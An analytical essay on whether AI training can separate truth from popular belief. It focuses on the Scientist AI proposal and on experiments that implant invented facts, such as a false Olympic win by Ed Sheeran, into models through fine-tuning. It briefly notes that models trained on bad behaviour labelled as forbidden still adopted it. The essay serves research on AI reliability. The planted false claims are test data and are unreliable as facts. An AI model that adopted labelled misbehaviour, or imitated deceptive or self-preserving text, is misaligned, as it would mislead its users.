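*Believe It or Not* (2025) intervened more directly by fine-tuning models on false facts and then applying truth probes. On multiple-choice questions, the probes' readings agreed closely with the false facts, but the probes worked less well in this format and had already leaned towards the false facts before fine-tuning. When a prompt told the model that it had trained on false facts and encouraged it to scrutinise its beliefs, the readings fell less for facts implanted by training than for facts asserted only in a prompt. A consensus variable would behave this way because it depends on what the training text says. However, a truth-and-report model might do the same if the new documents were its only evidence.

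Testing today's misconceptions is also difficult in practice because the correct response to a myth is usually a denial, so a probe can score well by recognising denials. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) tries to remove such cues from truthfulness benchmarks by asking a language model to write false answers that contain a negation but still assert the myth. Its instructions warn against writing a denial that is true, such as "No, the Great Wall is not visible from the Moon". The probes that Cho and colleagues trained on TruthfulQA may have benefited from such surface cues.

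Progress on TruthfulQA since the 2021 tests is hard to interpret. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that GPT-4, released in 2023, reached 60% on a multiple-choice version. The 2021 models had a different task, because they had to write their answers. TruthfulQA is also one of the most cited benchmarks of its kind, so its questions and corrections have become part of the text that later models train on. A newer model could answer the Great Wall question correctly because people now commonly write the correction.

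Less familiar myths avoid some of that problem. In *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026), people and language models rated 28 statements about autism. The models were wrong 44.8% of the time on average, and people endorsed significantly fewer myths. The models did better than people on myths that scientific literature has widely debunked, such as the idea that screen use causes autism. People did better on myths about social and emotional abilities, and only 15.2% of them accepted the claim that autistic people have no empathy. About a fifth of the participants had a close relationship with an autistic person, and the study suggests that this helped them in a way that learning from text could not.

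## Whether marking statements as claims keeps truth separate

Developers could also try to keep truth separate from popularity by changing the training data. A model could learn from records such as "this schoolbook states that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon", and never from the claim alone. Bengio and colleagues start from this idea in proposing Scientist AI, a system that would estimate how likely a statement is to be true. They argue that marking claims as claims will keep it from learning to repeat what people say. Several of them work at LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025 to develop the system.

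### Two kinds of record

The design turns every source into records of two kinds. A communication act records that someone said something, along with the author, place of publication and date. It is true as long as the person said it. A factual observation is a direct statement about the world, written in a distinct form called factual syntax. Bengio and colleagues reserve this form for direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven statements, and turn everything else into communication acts.

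| Source | Record | What the record treats as certain |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio says "Hello!" | Communication act | That he said it |
| A speaker calls red the best colour | Communication act | That the speaker said so |
| The Flat Earth Society's website says that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward | Communication act, dated 2025 | That the website said so |
| A program finishes a calculation | Factual observation | The result |

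The system treats a measurement in factual syntax as certain, so it would have to fit everything else around a wrong one. This would do more damage than a wrong claim in a communication act. It would be safer to record that a thermometer displayed 21 degrees than that the temperature was 21 degrees. Bengio and colleagues expect occasional sorting errors and recommend checks on data quality, but they give only requirements for the sorting, not a finished algorithm.

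Established science is hard to classify. LawZero's plain-language account, *The Case for Scientist AI*, gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement, whereas Bengio and colleagues treat published scientific theories as communication acts. If engineers wrote accepted theories in factual syntax, they would also mark the mistakes that experts share as facts in the data.

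Factual syntax is also used for hypotheses. "The Great Wall is visible from the Moon" can appear in this form as a latent variable, and users ask questions in the same form. In LawZero's example, someone enters "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and receives the answer 0.05.

### How a report trains the truth variable

The part that answers, called the Predictor, gives probabilities for statements, whereas the predictor in the SmartVault forecast video. Its training target is the Bayesian posterior that results from starting with a broad prior over causal models of the world, such as one that favours models with short descriptions, and updating on all the records.

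A second part, the Explainer, suggests latent statements that might help to explain a record, and the Predictor gives each of them a probability. Bengio and colleagues impose one firm rule on the Explainer. Whenever a record says that someone asserted X, "X is true" must be among the latent statements. With no other explanation on offer, the probability of the report is then

P(report) = P(X) × P(report | X) + P(not X) × P(report | not X)

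Training adjusts the terms on the right, including P(X), to make the reports in the data more probable. This gives the network a training signal about whether X is true, even though no record states it. Training on the observed statements alone would not provide this signal.

The rule guarantees that a variable with the right name exists, which rules out the crudest form of collapse, where the variable is missing. Because the rule can't by itself guarantee what the variable means, Bengio and colleagues also rely on an argument about which explanations fit the data best.

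### The argument that facts win

They assume that, with enough data, the most probable causal models will typically use facts about the world to explain what people say. They give several reasons. What people believe generally depends on how the world is, so a model that includes the relevant facts should predict reports better than one that treats each report as basic. One fact, such as "compound C has property P", can explain reports in many contexts. Facts also constrain one another, as discussed earlier.

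They also make an argument about meaning, which they call semantic anchoring. The same words describe the fact and the content of the claim, so one shared representation should be the most compact way to handle both. That representation has to fit paraphrases, translations, measurements, deductions and reports by many authors. If the network gave "X is true" a hidden, distorted meaning, it would need extra bits to describe the distortion and would fit the related evidence less well.

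The causal argument works for an astronaut who looks at the Earth from the Moon, because her report depends on what she can see. It works less well for a schoolbook that copied its claim from a cartoon, because the claim would be the same whether or not the Great Wall was visible.

The assumption could be correct and still not help. The publication of a cartoon and the popularity of a myth are both facts about the world. A causal model could use such facts to explain every schoolbook, without needing the claim "the wall is visible from the Moon" to explain anything. The model would satisfy the assumption, but its probability for the claim itself could be poorly founded.

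Bengio and colleagues argue that one fact can explain many reports, while a model would have to explain communication acts separately in each context. This is a good argument against a model that represents only assertions, but a consensus variable also explains many reports at once. In the earlier worked example, the consensus variable took slightly fewer bits than the truth until each claim had about two readings that depended on the facts.

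The Bayesian target makes the comparison more favourable to truth than ordinary training does. It avoids the bits that the worked example used to state each truth value, and a prior that favours short descriptions rewards a network for deriving many claims from a few facts, which the usual training loss doesn't. These advantages belong to the ideal posterior, which is too hard to compute exactly. Whether a real network would share them depends on the training objective, which Bengio and colleagues specify mainly by what its minimum must be.

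### The variable can hold the consensus

The Explainer must suggest "X is true", but it chooses the other explanations, and these can change the answer completely. Suppose 18 of 20 speakers say the wall is visible from the Moon and two say it isn't. Two astronauts who looked also say it isn't. Each speaker is wrong 10% of the time and each astronaut 5%.

If truth is the only explanation for what people say, each speaker changes the odds by a factor of nine and each astronaut by a factor of 19. Starting from even odds, the result is about five trillion to one that the wall is visible, and the astronauts make almost no difference.

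Now suppose the Explainer also suggests "most people believe that the wall is visible", and popular belief is right about 95% of claims. The 20 speakers then make it almost certain that most people believe the wall is visible, but they can't raise the odds that it is visible above 19 to one. The first astronaut brings those odds back to even, and the second makes them 19 to one against.

Both versions follow the rule. In the first, the variable named "true" has come to represent popular belief, which is collapse by relabelling. The second avoids this because popular belief has its own variable. An advantage of factual syntax is that statements about what people believe can have their own names and probabilities. But the Explainer is a learned model, and it may not suggest a shared misconception as the explanation.

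### Copying how often people assert something

The network might also set the variable to the probability that people assert X. Suppose 80% of the sources that mention X assert it and the rest deny it. The network could give "X is true" a probability of 80% and predict that sources assert X whenever it is true and deny it whenever it is false. It would then predict each record, taken by itself, as well as possible.

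This fails when the network has to explain two records about the same claim with one shared variable. It would predict that the two sources always agree, but in the data they disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). The network can fit this disagreement if the variable represents the majority view and each source departs from that view 20% of the time. Predicting records together therefore rules out the simple copy but still allows a consensus variable.

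Logical consistency catches a different substitute. The training objective penalises probabilities that contradict one another, and majority opinions can do that even if every individual is consistent. Here is an example with three speakers:

| Speaker | Is the wall visible from the Moon? | Are motorways as easy to see as the wall? | Are motorways visible from the Moon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | yes | yes | yes |
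| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Chen | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

If the first two majority answers are right, the third must be wrong. A network that gave each majority answer a probability of 90% would give "motorways are visible" only 10%, when consistency requires at least 80%. The penalty would push such a network away from the consensus.

A consistency test wouldn't steer training away from the simple copy. The shares of speakers who say yes are two thirds, two thirds and one third, which are consistent as probabilities. In general, averaging the opinions of people who are each consistent gives consistent probabilities. A training method therefore needs to test both for consistency and for predicting records together, because the copy passes the first test and the majority view can pass the second.

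The two checks together still miss some errors. A consistent false theory that everyone accepts, such as the four humours, passes both. Krestnikov's small models likewise showed no preference for correct answers over a single consistent false rule. The checks also work only on statements that are in the data or come from the Explainer, so if neither mentions motorways, the contradiction in the example never appears.

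### Does a wrong meaning cost extra bits?

The argument from semantic anchoring is convincing when the distortion is arbitrary. If "visible from the Moon" meant "visible from the Moon, except in documents from Canada", encoding the exception would take extra bits without saving any.

"What people generally say about X" is a much more natural meaning. People repeat a misconception in different words and languages, and they often accept some of its implications. A variable with this meaning would therefore fit most paraphrases, translations and reports without a list of exceptions. Measurements and deductions would distinguish it from truth, because they can contradict what people say. Bengio and colleagues include both among their anchors, but many subjects have few measurements and long chains of deduction, and in those subjects the consensus meaning may be simpler.

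They accept part of this objection, acknowledging that skill with language doesn't guarantee that a variable in factual syntax has its intended meaning. Where the anchoring is weak, they want the Predictor to give an uncertain answer or abstain. An ideal Bayesian system would do so if its prior gave enough weight to both meanings. But if a network's truth variable already represented the consensus, the network would have no basis for an uncertain answer when thousands of reports agreed.

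Another reply is that factual syntax might not work well in subjects where the network rarely saw it in training, since nearly all text outside mathematics and formal science would consist of communication acts. Bengio and colleagues answer that the rule on latent statements gives the network practice with factual syntax in every subject where people make claims. Medical studies, replicated measurements and proofs would add direct examples. Bengio and colleagues also rely on the structure of language to carry the distinction into new subjects. Practice with latent statements does teach a network to produce probabilities for factual statements, but those probabilities can be wrong in the way described above, because no record corrects them.

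### The tests they propose

Bengio and colleagues call these claims premises that need validation, and LawZero also writes that they would benefit from stress-testing. To test whether facts dominate the explanations, Bengio and colleagues suggest inspecting what the Explainer proposes and checking whether answers in the two forms are consistent across contexts. To test whether factual syntax has its intended meaning, they suggest using minimal pairs, which are pairs of questions that differ in only one respect.

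How useful each test is depends on whether a network with only a consensus variable could pass it.

| Proposed test | What a consensus variable would do |
|---|---|
| Ask about a claim in factual syntax and as a communication act | Give different answers for an unusual speaker, but the same answer for "most people say X" |
| Reword or translate the claim | Usually pass |
| Check contradictions and implications | Fail where majority opinions contradict one another |
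| Use factual syntax for a type of statement that training data contained mostly as communication acts | Pass wherever most people are right |

Comparing the two forms seems the most promising test, provided the testers use common misconceptions. They could ask how likely it is that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and how likely it is that a randomly chosen schoolbook says so. A system that separates truth from popularity should give very different answers. As with any test for relabelling, the testers need to know the right answer independently, and the correction must not already be the popular view in the training data.

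Failing these tests would mainly cast doubt on the system's accuracy. Bengio and colleagues argue separately for its safety, and that argument allows for some drift in meaning because they think serious harm would require many coordinated errors. They imagine a chatbot that harms users through 100 risky replies to each of 100 people. The Predictor would have to misjudge all 10,000 replies. If 1% of possible Predictors misjudged each reply, independently of the others, only one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would misjudge them all.

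They stress that the figure is only illustrative and that their theorem doesn't assume independence. Judgments can share a misconception, and if one popular belief about harmless advice determined all 10,000 judgments, the proportion could be as high as 1%. They also define danger relative to what the ideal posterior would predict, and their theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes from insufficient data. It wouldn't cover a misconception in the posterior itself either.

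### A partial answer on latent knowledge

The Predictor's data contains no human answers labelled as the truth, so the Predictor, unlike the SmartVault's reporter, can't do well just by imitating human labellers. A person's answer is a communication act, and predicting it is a separate task from estimating whether it is right.

Bengio and colleagues also rely on observed and latent statements using the same words, which lets a user ask about a latent variable directly in factual syntax. Asking in the syntax for claims would reveal only what a person would say. The Explainer has to write out the latent statements it relies on, and the Predictor gives each a probability that affects both the final answer and the training signal. An explanation that sounds good but doesn't support its conclusion should therefore create inconsistencies and raise the loss.

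They acknowledge that this solves only part of the problem. A network might hold information that no statement expresses, or make deductions in its hidden layers that never reach its answers. It might also contain a process that steers certain answers while producing mostly coherent explanations. They argue that their safety result still covers the dangerous cases.

Their answer is most useful against collapse by disuse. If the network has already computed that the diamond is gone and can put this into words, it can use the explanations to reach the answer. Their answer protects less against relabelling. Every step of an explanation is a statement with a probability, and if those probabilities reflect popular belief, the explanation can be orderly and consistent but still wrong, and readers who share the belief would not notice anything odd.

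### Training on documents marked as false

Experiments on current language models give a more direct reason to doubt that marking works. In *Negation Neglect* (2026), Mayne, McKinney and colleagues fine-tuned models on documents containing invented claims, for example that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. In one condition, the documents carried prominent warnings that the claims were false. Models treated the claims as true 2.5% of the time before training, 88.6% after training on documents with the warnings, and 92.4% after training on documents without them. The warnings reduced the increase by only about 4%.

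In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) found much the same when he tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model. He fine-tuned it on two scenarios from *Negation Neglect*, the one about Sheeran and one about an invented dentist in Portland. He also used shorter documents about 24 invented novelists and 50 other invented people and things. The table shows the share of answers that treated the material as false.

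| Training | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Other inventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents without warnings | 22% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Documents with warnings before and after | 22% | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| Documents without warnings, using Penman's method | 94% | 76% | 89% | 94% |

Penman's method adjusts the gradient, which determines how training changes each weight. He trained small additional networks to make this adjustment so that the model would answer as it does when a prompt describes the material as fictional. The additional networks also worked on documents that were not in their training data. The effect lasted through 656 training steps, during which models without the method came to treat the claims as true.

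The model can therefore store a claim together with the information that it is fictional, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't tend to produce that result. Penman reports that Mayne and colleagues attribute this to an inductive bias towards representing the claims as true. Weights that represent the claims as fictional exist, but they are unstable, and further fine-tuning moves the model away from them. Penman suggests that the warnings may also have too little influence because they make up a small part of each document.

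Connecting a warning with a claim does little to reduce the training loss. If every document about Sheeran's victory has the same sort of warning, the warning doesn't help to predict which words come next, but learning the details of the story does. A network that treats the story as true and one that treats it as fiction can predict the documents equally well, so which one training produces depends on the network's biases. A pretrained model already has ways of storing and recalling facts, and using them for the new story may be the easiest change to make.

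The position of a negation should matter for the same reason. "Ed Sheeran did not win the race" changes the words the network has to predict, while a warning in a separate sentence leaves every sentence about his victory unchanged. A communication act looks more like the separate warning, because "this magazine stated: Ed Sheeran won the race" keeps the whole claim intact after the label.

Using the same words for a fact and a claim could lead the network to treat the claim as a fact, although Bengio and colleagues expect the overlap to help it learn what the fact means. Learning to predict "Ed Sheeran won the race" inside a communication act may also raise the probability the network gives to the same words in factual syntax.

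Labelling behaviour as forbidden may also fail to stop a model from learning it. Penman reports that a model Mayne and colleagues trained on examples of bad behaviour labelled as forbidden adopted the behaviour almost as often as a model trained on the examples without labels. LawZero expects communication acts to keep the Predictor from imitating deceptive or self-preserving text. The result from Mayne and colleagues shows that a label alone doesn't have that effect in fine-tuning.

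### Does the result apply to the Scientist AI?

Fine-tuning differs from the Scientist AI's training in ways that could matter. The models in these experiments had already been trained on ordinary text, in which most plain statements are sincere, and the warnings appeared only in a short final stage. The Scientist AI would be trained with labels on every record from the beginning. Bengio and colleagues don't plan to start from a pretrained language model, although they say experiments that do could provide useful evidence. *Negation Neglect* suggests that such experiments might make the design look worse than it is.

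The training target also differs. The models in the experiments were trained to predict words, not to judge whether the claims were true. The Predictor would have to give "X is true" a probability and use it to explain the record. Penman's results suggest that a direct signal of this kind can help. He also tested a simpler method, in which the model learned the documents while imitating answers from a copy that had been told they were fictional. The model treated the Sheeran story as false in 95% of its answers and the dentist story in 100%. But in both methods the copy got this information from people, whereas the Scientist AI has to infer which claims are false from the rest of its data.

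A label on a communication act also carries less information than a warning, because it identifies the source without indicating whether the source is right. A rise in the probability of X after many reports therefore isn't necessarily a mistake, but it would be a mistake to ignore what the data shows about those sources.

Current models aren't good at weighing a claim by its source's reliability, even when the prompt states how reliable the source is. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave versions of Gemma and Qwen multiple-choice questions with four options, along with the answer of an "independent predictor" and how often that predictor was right. Both models moved substantially towards the predictor's answer even when the stated reliability was 25%, which makes the answer uninformative, or 0%, which means it must be wrong. They also moved further at a stated reliability of 1% than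 at 5%.

### Labels that help to predict something

Labels have more effect when they help a model predict its training data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues, in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024), fine-tuned models on definitions of made-up names, each marked with one of two meaningless tags. Definitions with one tag agreed with questions and answers in the training data, while definitions with the other did not. They then fine-tuned the models on new definitions, some with each tag, but without related questions. When tested, the models relied more on the new definitions whose tag had been reliable before.

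Unlike the warnings about Sheeran, the tags in that experiment helped to predict other text, because only one of them went with definitions that matched the answers. The model had to learn which tag that was, but it then applied what it had learned to names it had never been asked about. The Scientist AI would have to do something similar with authors and publications.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, labelled documents for most of pretraining by putting the web address of each document's source in front of its text, then removed the addresses for a final stage. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way matched ordinary pretraining on standard tasks with 33% less data. Adding a suitable address to a prompt could also change the model's behaviour, for example by making harmful text less likely. These results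 show that models can learn from source labels at this scale. But an address also reveals a document's style and subject, so the gains don't show that the model learned which sources are accurate.

*It's All Training* (2026) tested another kind of label. Its models learned from synthetic text with markers that showed whether a claim was confident or uncertain. In three of the four models, claims were less accurate when uncertainty markers dominated the model's reasoning. The share of accurate claims fell from 50% to 41% in one model and from 44% to 40% in another. All four models also made fewer claims in such cases. These markers describe the model's own confidence rather than the source of a statement, but the results show that a small model can learn to use such a label meaningfully if its training data does so consistently.

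Models can learn about sources without special labels. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) found that models that process images and text treat some news outlets as more credible than others, and that these preferences correlate with ratings by Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news organisations. The study covered only eight outlets, was mainly in English, and treats the ratings as one professional standard, not as the truth about any outlet. People also write about outlets' reputations, so a model could learn them from consensus alone.

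An author's reliability helps a network find the truth only if it is judged by something other than agreement. A network that scored authors by how often others agree with them would, like cultural consensus theory, favour those who repeat popular myths. Factual observations can provide an independent test. If measurements show that an author was right about a hundred disputed claims, the network can use that record as evidence for the author's claims that nobody has measured.

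The Scientist AI's labels would probably be most valuable where measurements and reports cover some of the same claims. There, the network could learn which kinds of source are right and then apply that knowledge elsewhere. It is uncertain how far that knowledge would carry over, because a journal that is reliable about the melting points of metals may still repeat common errors about child development.

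### How deep a learned claim goes

Asking a model directly whether the wall is visible from the Moon is a weak test, because the model may have learned little beyond the right reply. *Believe It or Not*, a study of implanted false facts, measures "belief depth". A belief is deep if the model applies it to related problems, keeps it when challenged, and represents it much as it represents ordinary knowledge. Fine-tuning on synthetic documents often produced beliefs that met these standards, but claims that contradicted basic world knowledge remained fragile. As Penman notes, the study also found that putting disclaimers in front of the documents did little to prevent belief.

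*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) gives another reason to test more than direct answers. It models a language model's choices in different tasks as the result of a single hidden number, the model's degree of belief in a claim, and finds that this describes the choices well. If a labelled claim changes that number, it could affect the model's choices in many tasks where nobody is asking about the claim.

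The same approach would suit the Scientist AI. If its data mentioned the Great Wall myth only in communication acts, testers could ask in factual syntax whether an astronaut on the Moon could use the wall to find Beijing, or whether an object 50 kilometres away must be wider than the wall for a person to see it. If the network had come to treat the reported myth as fact, the error should affect these answers even if it had learned to deny the myth itself. A deep belief could still be false, because a misconception can be deep in a model, as in a person, when it fits well with other beliefs.

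By late 2026, LawZero did not appear to have published experiments that test these premises. In July, LawZero (2026) announced an NVIDIA donation of computing resources to train and evaluate core components of the system, but reported no results. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, from November, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

Researchers could test this without building the complete system. They could train small models from scratch on two versions of the same invented world, one in ordinary text and one with each entry labelled as a communication act or a factual observation. Some claims would be popular but false, and the researchers would vary how many measurements bore on each. They could then ask the models about the false claims that no measurement covered. If the model trained on the labelled version did better only on claims with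 their own measurements, the measurements would explain the improvement. If it also did better on the others, it would have learned something about how people come to be wrong.
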